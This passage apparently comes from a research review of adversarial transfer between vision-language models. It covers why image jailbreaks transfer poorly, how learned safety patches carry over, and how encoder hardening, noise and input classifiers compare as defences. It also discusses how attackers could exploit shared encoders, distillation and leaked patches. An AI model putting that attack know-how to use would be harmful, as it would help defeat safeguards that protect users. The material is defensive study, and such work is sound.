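Gupta and colleagues next used 16 models from Prismatic, the suite in which Schaeffer's image jailbreaks had failed. They trained text strings on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Every string transferred to some of the models, but a single string's success rate could range from 0% on one target to 100% on another. Transfer tended to be stronger when the target had the same language model as the sources. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

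That last finding was nearly guaranteed because the models received no images. The experiment effectively tested language models, several of which were both sources and targets. The finding still contrasts sharply with the failure of image jailbreaks on the same suite.

To find where image jailbreaks fail to transfer, Gupta and colleagues showed the models 100 small photographs and compared their internal states at three points. Right after the projector, no two models had similar states. By the last layer, the states were very similar again in models that shared a language model. The researchers then bypassed the encoder and projector and directly optimised the image vectors that enter the language model. These jailbreaks did transfer. They conclude that the projector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring, which agrees with Schaeffer's finding that an image could fail on a model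 that differed only in how its projector was trained.

The experiment is good evidence that the failure of image changes to transfer arises before the language model. But it seems to conflict with the emphasis on similar representations, because the vectors transferred where the models' states were least alike. The condition in the proof helps explain this, since it concerns the weights that a network applies to its representation. Multimodal models built on the same or closely related language models may respond similarly to an inserted vector, whatever their projectors normally produce. If so, this result is close to the one for the fine-tuned Llamas.

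### Pixels are a shared input too

The idea that images bypass a language model's normal input predates this study. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) pointed out that some multimodal models insert image vectors directly among the word vectors, so whoever controls the image can act on the model's internal state.

By the proof's definitions, however, an image patch is an input-space change, because every model receives the same pixels. If two models computed the same function of those pixels, a patch would have the same effect on both, even if their projectors differed. For example, rotating a projector's output does no harm if the language model is trained on the rotated vectors. Different coordinates therefore can't be enough to stop an image jailbreak from transferring. The two models must also respond differently to the altered image, which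 the proof rules out by assuming that they compute identical functions.

Text is also less special than the account suggests, because models share the characters of a text just as they share the pixels of an image, and each model then processes them in its own way. The 2026 version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes its transfer to a "shared, discrete tokenizer", but different families of language models usually have different tokenizers. The 15 models that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested had only 11,511 vocabulary entries in common. Each model also uses its own table to turn tokens into vectors.

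The remaining claim, that models agree more about unusual text than about unusual images, is empirical, but there is a plausible reason for it. Suppose two models have the same encoder and language model but different projectors, and ordinary photographs vary along one encoder feature, a, but hardly at all along another, b. The source model's projector outputs a + 0.8b and the target model's outputs a − 0.5b. Both models answer ordinary questions about photographs alike, because b is close to zero. But an optimiser working on the source model can still change b, and a patch that raises b by 2 shifts the source projector's output by 1.6 and the target's by −1.

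In a case like this, an image acts like a change to the internal state because it relies on directions in the encoder's feature space where training never forced the two projectors to agree. One could test for this by measuring whether a patch moves the encoder's features mainly in directions that ordinary photographs rarely use.

The example also implies that some images should transfer well. FigStep's pictures of typed requests work on many models, presumably because the encoders have learned to pass on readable words. Gupta and colleagues list such pictures among earlier successes, along with images that make a model generally toxic and images made for a single request. Their own claim concerns universal images that make a model carry out any harmful request, which is a harder goal. Even noise-like changes can partly transfer, since Jain and colleagues note that perturbed images made for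 ordinary classifiers can also fool the encoders of multimodal models.

Text changes also vary in how well they transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona transfer far more often than ciphers, although both are text. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the prompts that generalised best contained more real English words. A change seems to transfer when it has a meaning that many models have learned, and text may have more of that kind of meaning than optimised pixels do.

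Early-fusion models would make a good test of whether the projector is the problem, because they have no projector between a separate encoder and a language model. If it is, images should transfer better between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge not studying such models as a limitation, and the one result they cite, on a model they class as early-fusion, counts against their account. Another group found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between versions of this model, Chameleon. It converts pictures into tokens from a fixed list, so its images enter in much the same way as its text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models represent images too differently, which may be right, but then the projector isn't essential to the explanation.

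### Too much freedom, or the wrong coordinates

Fort's measurements suggest a rival explanation, that continuous inputs give an optimiser too much freedom. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16. In a language model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token required changing about eight input tokens, or 1/24 of a single token's vector when the attack changed the vector directly. The two methods gave similar control per bit of input, within a factor of two, so the vectors' advantage came almost entirely from holding more bits.

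With such a large space to search, an optimiser can easily find a solution that works only on the source model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that this happens with images. It would also explain why Rakotonirina's vectors did better than text on their source model but worse on others.

Restricting the image should make it transfer better if the problem is too much freedom, but if mismatched projectors are to blame, a restriction should help only when it happens to keep the image to directions in which the projectors agree.

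Later work, such as *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, reports universal images that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting on a single source model. That can't be the whole reason, since Schaeffer's images also failed with eight source models. But if images can transfer between ordinary multimodal models, then the projector makes transfer harder without preventing it, and it's wrong to say simply that text transfers and images don't.

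A weaker version of the claim could still be true, that an image transfers only as far as the models' geometry agrees. But this version becomes impossible to refute if any successful transfer counts as proof that the models were aligned. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the alignment first and use it to predict which images will transfer. Changing the alignment directly is a stronger test. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that aligning the models' representation spaces restored transfer for both image jailbreaks and soft prompts. This makes misaligned representations a likely cause of the failures, though aligning two models may also make them respond more similarly to the same pixels, which would improve transfer under any of these explanations.

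### The puzzle for safety patches

If Gupta and colleagues are right, an image patch should transfer poorly and a text patch should transfer well. DAVSP fits the first prediction, since its border helped the source model far more than the target models. The second prediction holds best for text with a plain meaning. UniGuard's handwritten sentence mostly protected target models better than its learned text suffix. How much the suffix from Llama-2 helped GPT-4 depended heavily on the benchmark.

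ESIII is an exception. Hao and colleagues report that its image protected models with different connectors, although the safety sentences alone did little on those models. Either a learned image can work through a projector it was never trained on, or something other than the learned pixels protected those models.

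## Whether a learned image can help models it was not trained on

On ordinary tasks, a learned image can work through a projector it was never trained on. Tests on these tasks are easier to interpret than safety tests, because a model that answers a question about a photograph of a frog with nonsense gets it wrong, whereas most safety tests would count the nonsense as a success for the defence.

The main study is the 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues on a method they call Transferable Visual Prompting (a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built DAVSP). They trained border patches on MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP and tested each patch on six models: those two, BLIP-2, VPGTrans, BLIVA and VisualGLM. The tasks included naming the object in CIFAR-10 photographs, reading digits from house numbers (SVHN) and counting objects. For recognition tasks, they prompted the model with "This is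 a photo of a" and took as its answer the class name to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next, so a model couldn't score well by refusing or rambling.

### Why plain patches hurt other models

A plain patch, trained only to make the right answers more likely on the source model, often made other models worse. With a plain patch trained on MiniGPT-4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 4.09 points across the six models. That average includes MiniGPT-4 itself, which gained 5.05 points. The other five lost an average of 5.92 points, and BLIVA and VisualGLM lost more than 10 each.

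To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues plotted the visual features of InstructBLIP and BLIVA in two dimensions. Photographs of different classes formed separate clusters, which merged when MiniGPT-4's patch was added. They attribute this "cross-model feature corruption" to overfitting, in which the patch amplifies features that only the source model can use and disrupts what the other models learned in pretraining.

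The diagnosis is probably incomplete. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the same vision encoder, so a patched photograph should produce much the same features in both, yet the patch helped one model and hurt the other. The difference must therefore arise later, in how each model's connector and language model use those features, as in the earlier example of two projectors that give similar outputs for ordinary photographs but different outputs for unusual ones.

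### A penalty and a pull towards meaning

The two remedies are extra terms in the training loss:

L(δ) = L_task(δ) + λ₁ · ½‖f(T(x)) − f(x)‖² − λ₂ · exp(τ · sim(g(T(x)), h(d)))

The first extra term penalizes how far the patch moves the features f of the source model's vision encoder. The second rewards similarity between the patched image and a description d, such as "This is a photo of a frog", as measured by a separate CLIP model with image encoder g and text encoder h. The function sim is cosine similarity, τ is a scaling factor, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. Training averages the full objective over many images.

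A penalty on the size of the change can help other models even though it never involves them. In the two-projector example, where the source's output was a + 0.8b and the target's was a − 0.5b, raising b by 2 shifted the source by 1.6 and the target by −1. The smallest change that shifts the source by 1.6 instead raises a by 0.98 and b by 0.78, which shifts the target by +0.59. The penalty favours this smaller change, which helps both models.

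The pull towards CLIP means the patch has to make images easier to identify for another encoder as well as for the source model. The border can't contain each image's label, because the same border is used for every image, whether it shows a frog or a lorry.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for patches trained on MiniGPT-4. The middle row is EVP, an earlier method that varies the training images and normalises the gradient. Transferable Visual Prompting builds on it.

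| Patch | CIFAR-10, all six models | CIFAR-10, source | CIFAR-10, other five | SVHN, all six models | SVHN, source | SVHN, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | −4.09 | +5.05 | −5.92 | +9.91 | +26.76 | +6.54 |
| EVP | +0.28 | +10.62 | −1.79 | +17.48 | +35.42 | +13.89 |
| EVP with both remedies | +3.83 | +10.98 | +2.41 | +24.72 | +36.35 | +22.39 |

Zhang and colleagues report averages over all six models, including MiniGPT-4, the source model. With both remedies, the average change on CIFAR-10 is +3.83 points, and nearly half of the total gain came from MiniGPT-4. The other five models changed by +4.71, +9.28, +4.07, −1.75 and −4.28 points, an average of +2.41. On SVHN, most of the improvement came from transfer to the other models.

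Better optimisation provided about half of the jump from the first row to the last, so the remedies don't account for all of it. Which remedy helps more depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone brought the six-model average to +3.81, almost the full result, while the pull towards CLIP alone gave +1.91. On SVHN, the pull alone gave +24.68, compared with +20.84 for the penalty.

The width of the border also mattered. With a border 5 pixels wide, which covers only 9% of the canvas, the other five models gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.4 points they gained with the standard 30-pixel border. With an 80-pixel border, MiniGPT-4 still gained 6.9 points, but the others lost 5.0. This fits the idea that too much freedom lets an optimiser find solutions that work only on the source model, although an 80-pixel border also shrinks the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels.

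### The learned content matters on ordinary tasks

These results suggest that the learned content of a patch contributes substantially to its effect. All three kinds of patch in the table shrink the photograph by the same amount and fill the same frame, so they differ only in the pixels in that frame. BLIVA read 33.32% of the SVHN digits correctly with no patch, 27.02% with the plain patch, 36.11% with EVP and 60.28% with both remedies.

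A border that Zhang and colleagues trained for another task is an even better control. They trained it on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP together to recognise everyday objects from CIFAR-100, then applied it to SVHN. The four models not used in training gained an average of 1.3 points, compared with 23.3 points from a border trained on the same two models for SVHN itself. A blank or random border would have been a useful addition, but shrinking the picture or adding a colourful frame seems unlikely to explain that gap.

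A transferred patch sometimes works nearly as well as fine-tuning the target model. BLIVA reached 97.78% on CIFAR-10 with a border patch learned on InstructBLIP, and 98.14% when it was instead fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights.

Averages can still make transfer look broader than it is. On a test of recognising aircraft manufacturers, the patch trained on MiniGPT-4 with both remedies raised the six-model average by 5.21 points, but MiniGPT-4 itself gained 25.44 points and the other five models gained only 1.16 on average. VisualGLM scored 4.02% on this test with several different patches, and BLIP-2 fell to the same score with the patch trained on InstructBLIP, so both models were probably giving the same answer to every picture.

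### Which models benefit

The next table averages the gains from the full method over six tasks. The language models are from the paper's appendix. (One of the tasks is scored by AUROC and the rest by accuracy, so the averages are only a rough guide.)

| Tested on | Language model | Patch from MiniGPT-4 | Patch from InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | +21.0 (source) | +6.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna | +6.4 | +20.4 (source) |
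| BLIP-2 | Flan-T5 | +8.6 | +12.0 |
| VPGTrans | Vicuna | +6.7 | +7.4 |
| BLIVA | Vicuna | +6.5 | +14.0 |
| VisualGLM | ChatGLM | +1.6 | +5.4 |

InstructBLIP's patches help BLIVA most, and VisualGLM gains least from either source. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VisualGLM is difficult because its language model differs from the others, which they describe as all based on the LLaMA architecture. But their appendix lists BLIP-2's language model as Flan-T5, which isn't based on LLaMA. BLIP-2 still gains more from InstructBLIP's patches than MiniGPT-4 or VPGTrans do, although those two share InstructBLIP's language model.

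How the models are related explains the pattern better. InstructBLIP takes its connector from BLIP-2, and BLIVA extends InstructBLIP. This supports the view that transfer depends on shared components, particularly the connector, which Schaeffer and colleagues also found critical for image jailbreaks. VisualGLM is one clear exception. On the counting task, InstructBLIP's patch raised VisualGLM's accuracy from 13.43% to 35.63%, the largest gain of any unseen model. Without that task, VisualGLM's average gain from InstructBLIP would be only 2.0 points.

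All six models also use a vision encoder with the same structure, ViT-G/14. The experiment therefore can't show whether a patch would still work with a different encoder, as DAVSP's border had to when it was moved from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2-VL. Shared fragile features and similar representations could still explain transfer within this family. The benefit from CLIP is consistent with both explanations, since CLIP is a smaller encoder with different weights.

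InstructBLIP is generally the better source model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on 13 vision-language datasets, which should give it more knowledge for a border to draw on. Training a border on both models at once helps less than the headline averages suggest, because those averages include two source models instead of one. On the four models that neither training run used, the joint border gained 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.3 on SVHN, compared with 6.5 and 23.7 for the border trained on InstructBLIP alone. On counting, the joint border did only half as well as the InstructBLIP border.

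The task closest to safety, judging whether a meme is hateful, showed some of the smallest gains, so better digit recognition evidently doesn't imply better recognition of harm. The five unseen models gained 1.3 AUROC points from the patch trained on MiniGPT-4 and 1.7 from the one trained on InstructBLIP. The source models themselves gained only 3.6 and 0.9 points, so the patches had little benefit to transfer.

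### Patterns that make objects easier to recognise

Work on image classifiers had already shown that optimised patterns can help a model. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained one small patch for each class of object, to be stuck on objects in that class. Patches covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3%. On pictures with fog, blur and similar corruptions, the average gain was 31.7 points. They also printed some patches and taped them to household objects. A classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of camera positions without its patch and 83% with it.

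Whoever applies such a patch already knows what the object is, so the patch can encode that information, but a safety patch can't encode the answer because it is the same for every request. Salman and colleagues didn't set out to test transfer, but they describe optimising some patterns, including the patches on household objects and textures for simulated vehicles, on one classifier, ResNet-50, and testing them on a smaller relative, ResNet-18. Both the patches and the textures improved recognition. If the descriptions are right, the patterns transferred between the two networks, though the paper is inconsistent about which network the patches were made for.

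Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested transfer directly in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*. They optimised the surface texture of a three-dimensional object, such as a car, so that classifiers would recognise it from many angles and in different lighting. Textures covering the whole object transferred reasonably well among four classifiers, but a masked version, which had a bigger effect on the source model, transferred poorly. A bigger effect on the source model didn't mean a bigger effect on other models for plain border patches either.

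They also altered individual ImageNet pictures in ways that protected them against attack. Under a fairly weak projected gradient descent attack, a VGG16 classifier's accuracy was 1.4% on the original pictures and 59.2% on the altered ones. Making these changes again required knowing the correct label in advance.

### Why protection might transfer more easily than attack

A safety patch may protect a target model even if it loses most of its strength when transferred, because it only has to strengthen a tendency to refuse that developers have already trained into the model. A jailbreak has to overcome that tendency and then get a useful answer out of the model.

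In the linear example, the transferred patch still shifted the target's score by 0.63, enough to make the model refuse a disguised harmful request at −0.5. Now suppose an attack loses the same share of its strength and lowers the score of a plainly worded harmful request from 2 to 1.37. That is still above the threshold of 0, so the model still refuses. Protection and attack transferred equally well here, but only protection changed the outcome. (The advantage comes entirely from where the requests start. An attack of the same strength would succeed on a borderline request that scores 0.5.)

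Protection should also transfer more easily than an attack because a refusal can be much shorter than a set of harmful instructions. If a partly transferred change keeps the reply as intended with a probability of 0.95 at each token, the model produces a five-token refusal 77% of the time and 100 tokens of instructions 0.6% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, and a refusal can fail after its opening words.

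The geometry of classifiers, however, gives a reason to doubt that a learned image will help other models. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Amicable Aid* that one perturbation that helps many images is harder to find than one that harms them. A helpful perturbation must put every image in the region for its correct class, while a harmful one can move each image anywhere outside that region. They made helpful perturbations easier to find by retraining the classifier on modified images, which isn't an option for someone who can only add a patch. Their argument is about many images on one model, but if a helpful perturbation is hard to find on the source model, there is less benefit to transfer to others.

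Making a model refuse harmful requests is in one respect easier than jailbreaking it. Harmful requests all call for much the same response, so a patch can push them all towards one region, whereas a universal jailbreak has to produce a different useful answer to each request. The task becomes harder when the model must also keep answering harmless requests, because the patch then has to leave those on the other side of the boundary between refusing and answering.

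The best experimental support comes from the DAVSP study, in which Zhang and colleagues edited the internal state of LLaVA-1.5-13B along their harmfulness vector v. They based the vector on earlier research that included *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), whose main finding is in the title. For a request with internal state h and score s = v · h, the edit was

h_new = h + (s_target − s) · v

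They raised scores below the average for harmful requests up to that average, and in a separate test lowered scores above the average for harmless requests down to that one. The resistance rates, in percent, were:

| Test | Before | Score raised | Score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 43.00 | 70.40 | 38.60 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 90.11 | 95.10 | 73.74 |

(The FigStep baseline seems to lack the safety text that the researchers describe adding. With the text, it would be 44.20%, which hardly changes the result.)

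On this model, a push along the harmfulness direction strengthened resistance more easily than it weakened it. Raising the score removed about half of the failures on both FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while lowering it removed only 10% of the refusals on FigStep and 18% on MM-SafetyBench. In percentage points, raising the score had the larger effect on FigStep and lowering it had the larger effect on MM-SafetyBench, because the model started with far more failures on FigStep and far more refusals on MM-SafetyBench.

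That asymmetry may not be general. The two edits moved the model's state by different amounts, and many FigStep requests may have had low scores already, so lowering them changed nothing. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a refusal direction from one language model into another, which supports the idea that models have a similar refusal mechanism for a transferred change to act on, but an attacker could exploit the same similarity. The edit to LLaVA was made inside one model, so it is not evidence that a patch trained on another model would shift LLaVA's state in the same way.

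A patch also works only if the model already has some tendency to refuse, which the patch can strengthen. A model with little safety training, such as Vicuna, may have only a weak tendency.

The published results don't suggest that refusal is easy to transfer. If it were, safety patches should transfer at least as well as patches for ordinary tasks. Averaged over six ordinary tasks, patches trained on MiniGPT-4 gave unseen models 28% of the gain they gave MiniGPT-4, and patches trained on InstructBLIP gave 45% of the gain they gave InstructBLIP. DAVSP's border added little to the safety text on any of its targets. The comparison is unfair to DAVSP, because the text had already stopped most attacks, two of the three targets had different encoders, and DAVSP's training included neither of the remedies for feature corruption.

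No published study appears to compare protection and attack under matched conditions. A fair test would train two borders of the same size on the same source model, one to make it refuse disguised harmful requests and one to make it comply with undisguised ones. It would then apply both borders to the same target models, using requests that start equally far from the refusal threshold. The judge would have to count broken answers separately, because otherwise a border that only confused the target would look like successful protection.

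## What each explanation implies for defenders and attackers

The four explanations lead to different advice. If models share fragile features, hardening a vision encoder should weaken both attacks and learned patches. If the learned pixels do almost nothing, an operator can skip them. The predictions below are inferences from the explanations, and most appear untested on safety patches.

| Explanation | What a defender should do | What an attacker gains | How long a patch should last | A result that would count against it |
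|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fragile features | Harden the encoder, then train a new patch on it | Attacks made on one ordinary encoder work on others | Until the developer hardens or replaces the encoder | A faint patch keeps its full effect on a hardened encoder |
| Convergent representations | Train on the open model most similar to the target | Attacks travel further as models grow alike | Through many updates | Making two models more alike doesn't help a patch transfer |
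| Shared components and data | Train on close relatives and retrain after each update | One attack reaches many products built from the same parts | Until the next round of training | A patch transfers well between models with no parts or data in common |
| Learned content does little | Use a plain instruction and cheap image processing | A learned patch adds no further obstacle | The instruction lasts as long as models follow it | A learned patch clearly beats random pixels on a target model |

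### Hardening the vision encoder

The usual way to harden an encoder is adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm finds the small change to an image that does the most damage, then updates the weights θ so that the network copes with it:

min over θ of the average of [max L(θ, x + δ)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Hardening makes the network less sensitive to small input changes, including helpful ones. In the linear example with 10,000 weak features, the best patch raises the source model's score by 3.1, and the best attack of the same size lowers it by 3.1. If hardening cuts every weight to a fifth, both changes shrink to 0.63.

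If hardening doesn't change the starting scores, the defender may still benefit overall. Before hardening, the attack lowered the score of a plainly worded harmful request from 2 to −1.1, so the model complied. After hardening, the score only falls to 1.37. A patch trained on the hardened model can still raise a disguised request from −0.5 to just above 0, but a patch from another model that keeps a fifth of its strength adds only 0.13, which leaves the score below 0. The order of hardening and patch training matters because a patch trained before hardening is probably useless afterwards.

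Malik and colleagues measured what hardening does to jailbreaks. They optimised attack images against each of their LLaVA versions with Qi and colleagues' method, and paired the images with about 1,200 provocative prompts. The table gives the number of toxic replies at three limits on the size of the attack:

| Vision encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
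| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of the model also trained on perturbed images | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Like FARE, Sim-CLIP is a hardened copy of CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L learned from perturbed images and their captions on a much larger scale, and it resists large perturbations much better. At the largest perturbation limit, FARE does worse than ordinary CLIP. A border patch has no such limit, so light hardening may not weaken it much.

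The table has no row for ordinary images with no attack. The prompts draw toxic replies by themselves, so the image probably didn't cause some of the 196 replies in the best case.

Hardening can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. On unmodified pictures, the average captioning score was 100.3 with CLIP, 96.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 87.6 with FARE. The drop can be larger for reading. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, accuracy was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and only 21.0% with AdvXL-H, another hardened encoder. A model that reads that badly might resist FigStep's typed requests only because it can't read them.

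A developer can't protect a model by hardening everything except the encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried this with ordinary CLIP, the captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and strong attacks still brought it to about zero.

The transfer results also fit the prediction, at least for attacks. Perturbations that ruined the ordinary CLIP version's captions lowered the FARE version's score only from about 118 to 114. If a safety patch works through the same fragile features, it should lose its effect in the same way.

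*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) tested transferred jailbreaks directly by optimising an attack image on MiniGPT-4 and giving it to two versions of LLaVA. Replacing CLIP with a hardened encoder, Sim-CLIP+, lowered the attack's success rate from 34.0% to 19.3% on one version and from 28.0% to 15.0% on the other. The test used only 25 harmful requests, so each drop amounts to about three or four requests. Hossain and Imteaj found almost no loss in captioning performance, whereas Malik and colleagues measured a clear loss for the related Sim-CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also reports that a LLaVA model with a hardened encoder resists jailbreaks.

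None of these studies tested a learned safety patch. In the closest work, *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) learned image prompts that adapt a frozen image classifier to a new task, using one ordinary classifier and three adversarially trained ones. Prompts learned on the ordinary classifier looked like noise and gave no robustness to attack. Prompts learned on the adversarially trained classifiers contained recognisable shapes and textures and inherited much of the classifiers' robustness, with some loss of ordinary accuracy.

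Defenders can train a useful patch on a hardened model, though it will probably look quite different from one trained on a standard model. It might also transfer better, since Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred better from lightly hardened classifiers. For the same reason, a hardened encoder that anyone can download may also help attackers develop attacks that transfer better.

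### If models keep growing more alike

If the convergence view is right, a defender without access to the target's weights should optimize the patch on the open model whose representations are closest to the target's. The patch should then keep working after most updates to the target, and it might work better on next year's models than on this year's.

Attackers benefit from the same trend. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transferred better after they distilled the source model from the target, and distillation needs only the target's answers. A defender could do the same before training a patch.

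Convergence helps attackers more than defenders because an attacker can try many times. Suppose each attack has an independent 10% chance of transferring. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If convergence doubles the chance per attack to 20%, that rises to 89%. A patch whose effect also doubles goes from stopping 10% of attacks to stopping 20%, so 80% still get through.

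Results from Malik and colleagues cast doubt on this view. They fitted a linear map from each hardened encoder's features to CLIP's. With this map, AdvXL-H still did well at matching pictures to CLIP's descriptions of them, so the two encoders seem to organise images in broadly similar ways. Yet perturbations made on CLIP had no visible effect on the AdvXL-H version of LLaVA, whose captions scored 108.43 without the attack and 108.35 with it. Similar representations were evidently not enough for small pixel changes to transfer. A border patch might behave differently, and a fitted linear map is a looser test of similarity than a rotation.

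Distillation offers a more direct test. Researchers could train one patch on a student model before distilling it from the target and another afterward, then compare the two patches on the target. If the patch trained after distillation did no better, convergence would be hard to defend as an explanation.

### Close relatives and common weak points

If shared components and data explain transfer, a defender should train the patch on a close relative of the target, ideally an earlier version of the same model, and retrain it after every update. Schaeffer and colleagues' attack images lost most of their effect on a copy of the original model that had only been trained for longer, so even a minor update could weaken the patch.

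Retraining the patch is practical if a suitable related model exists. A proprietary model may have no open relative, and then only its developer can train the patch properly. But the developer could also change the model's weights, which makes a patch less attractive.

Widely reused parts are also a shared point of failure. Jain and colleagues note that multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of their pretrained encoders. An attacker who studies CLIP is therefore studying part of many products, even if a jailbreak usually requires more than a shared encoder.

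Adding a stronger encoder beside the weak one doesn't fix this, so the developer has to remove the weak one. Malik and colleagues attacked versions of LLaVA that had one or two encoders, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The captioning score under attack was 75.58 with the hardened encoder AdvXL-G alone, 8.36 with CLIP alone and 10.88 with both.

A model with unusual components would be harder to attack with perturbations developed on other models, but its operator couldn't use a patch developed on another model either. Good transfer between models with nothing in common would be evidence against this explanation. ESIII's cross-model test may already be close to such a case, although its models' encoders learned from at least the same general kind of data.

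### A plain instruction and some noise

A sceptic would write a safety sentence and process the image with little compute, rather than train a patch. Malik and colleagues provide some support for the image processing. Adding random noise to each picture raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the hardened models, with little harm to its performance on unmodified pictures.

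The noise seems to work by undoing the attack inside the encoder. As the noise increased, the similarity between the features of attacked and unattacked pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means identical direction. In the hardened model, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, so the noise had little to repair.

The protection held against an attacker who optimised over many noisy copies of the picture, but failed against one who had full knowledge of the defence. These attacks also aimed to spoil captions and answers, not to draw out harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to ordinary pictures made toxic replies more common, so an operator should test the noise on harmless traffic first.

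Instructions helped much less in the same study. Warning an ordinary LLaVA that the image might be perturbed gave only marginal gains, which suggests that text can't correct the errors once the encoder has misrepresented the image. Telling a model to refuse harmful requests is a different defense, and it has worked well in several patch studies.

On this view, adding a learned patch to these measures doesn't hinder an attacker. Noise also does little to stop readable requests like FigStep's.

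### When the attacker knows the patch

Patches run on the operator's server, so users never see them directly. Most patch papers assume that the attacker doesn't know the patch, and their results apply only while that is true.

A patch can leak through a model's replies. Zhou and colleagues found that a model sometimes mentions their suffix, mostly when the request is short. An attacker could also train a similar patch by following the published method on the same open model. If ten services use the same patch because it transfers well, a single leak exposes all ten.

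When a known patch transfers, an attacker can add it to any open model on which it works and look for attacks there, without sending suspicious requests to the real service. Whether those attacks work on the service depends on how well attacks transfer. If models share fragile features or similar representations, attacks developed on one should help against the others. The attacker needs a model closely related to the service's if only closely related models share weaknesses. Jain and colleagues classify 36 of 65 studies as assuming no access to the model's internals, so keeping the weights private doesn't rule out attacks.

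*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that informed attackers could defeat all 12 defences tested, including Zhou's suffix, and usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable evaluation of a transferred image patch. Until someone does, an operator should assume that a patch mainly stops people who don't know about it. Changing the patch regularly would limit the damage from a leak, though patches trained in the same way on the same model may have the same weaknesses.

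### Patches, safety training and input classifiers

The main attraction of a learned patch is that it's quick to make. Zhou and colleagues optimised their 20-token suffix in only a few hours. The suffix reduced quality somewhat, lowering scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4 and from 8.32 to 7.81 for GPT-3.5. The operator needs the weights of one open model and control over the deployed model's input.

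Safety training needs the deployed model's weights, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model, but it can have a very large effect. Vicuna had little safety training, and even with Zhou's defensive suffix it resisted PAIR less well than Llama-2 did without a defence, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Safety training the language model seems to help less when the attack comes through a picture. In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, the optimised image succeeded 34.0% of the time on a LLaVA built on Vicuna and 28.0% on a larger one built on Llama-2. Pictures that combined typed requests with violent scenes succeeded 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Safety training doesn't reliably stop informed attackers either, since three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated train the model on attacks.

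A separate input classifier checks a request before the model receives it. The operator has to run the classifier on every request but doesn't need access to the model's weights. Because the classifier doesn't work by changing the model's behaviour, it doesn't depend on the model resembling any other, and it should keep working when the model is updated.

The protection depends heavily on the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG's garbled strings from 58% to 1%, but the success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary English, fell only from 82% to 81%. When the attacker adjusted GCG to produce more probable text, its success rate rose to 14%.

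For images, Hossain and Imteaj tested JailGuard, which alters the input several times and looks for unusual variation in the model's replies. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it depends on the deployed model's own safety training and has to run that model repeatedly. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Defence | Optimised image, Vicuna version | Optimised image, Llama-2 version | Violent pictures with typed text, Vicuna version | Violent pictures with typed text, Llama-2 version |
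|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.0 | 28.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| JailGuard | 26.0 | 21.0 | 71.3 | 65.0 |
| Sim-CLIP+ encoder | 19.3 | 15.0 | 72.3 | 64.1 |

The hardened encoder works better against optimised images. The two defences perform about equally against pictures with readable content, and neither comes close to stopping them. The test didn't include a learned patch, and no published study appears to compare a transferred image patch with safety training and an input classifier on the same attacks.

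A company that reaches its model only through an API can't retrain the model or replace its encoder. It can use a classifier, a plain instruction, or a patch of pixels or tokens learned on another model. Only the patch relies on the deployed model responding to it the same way that other model did.
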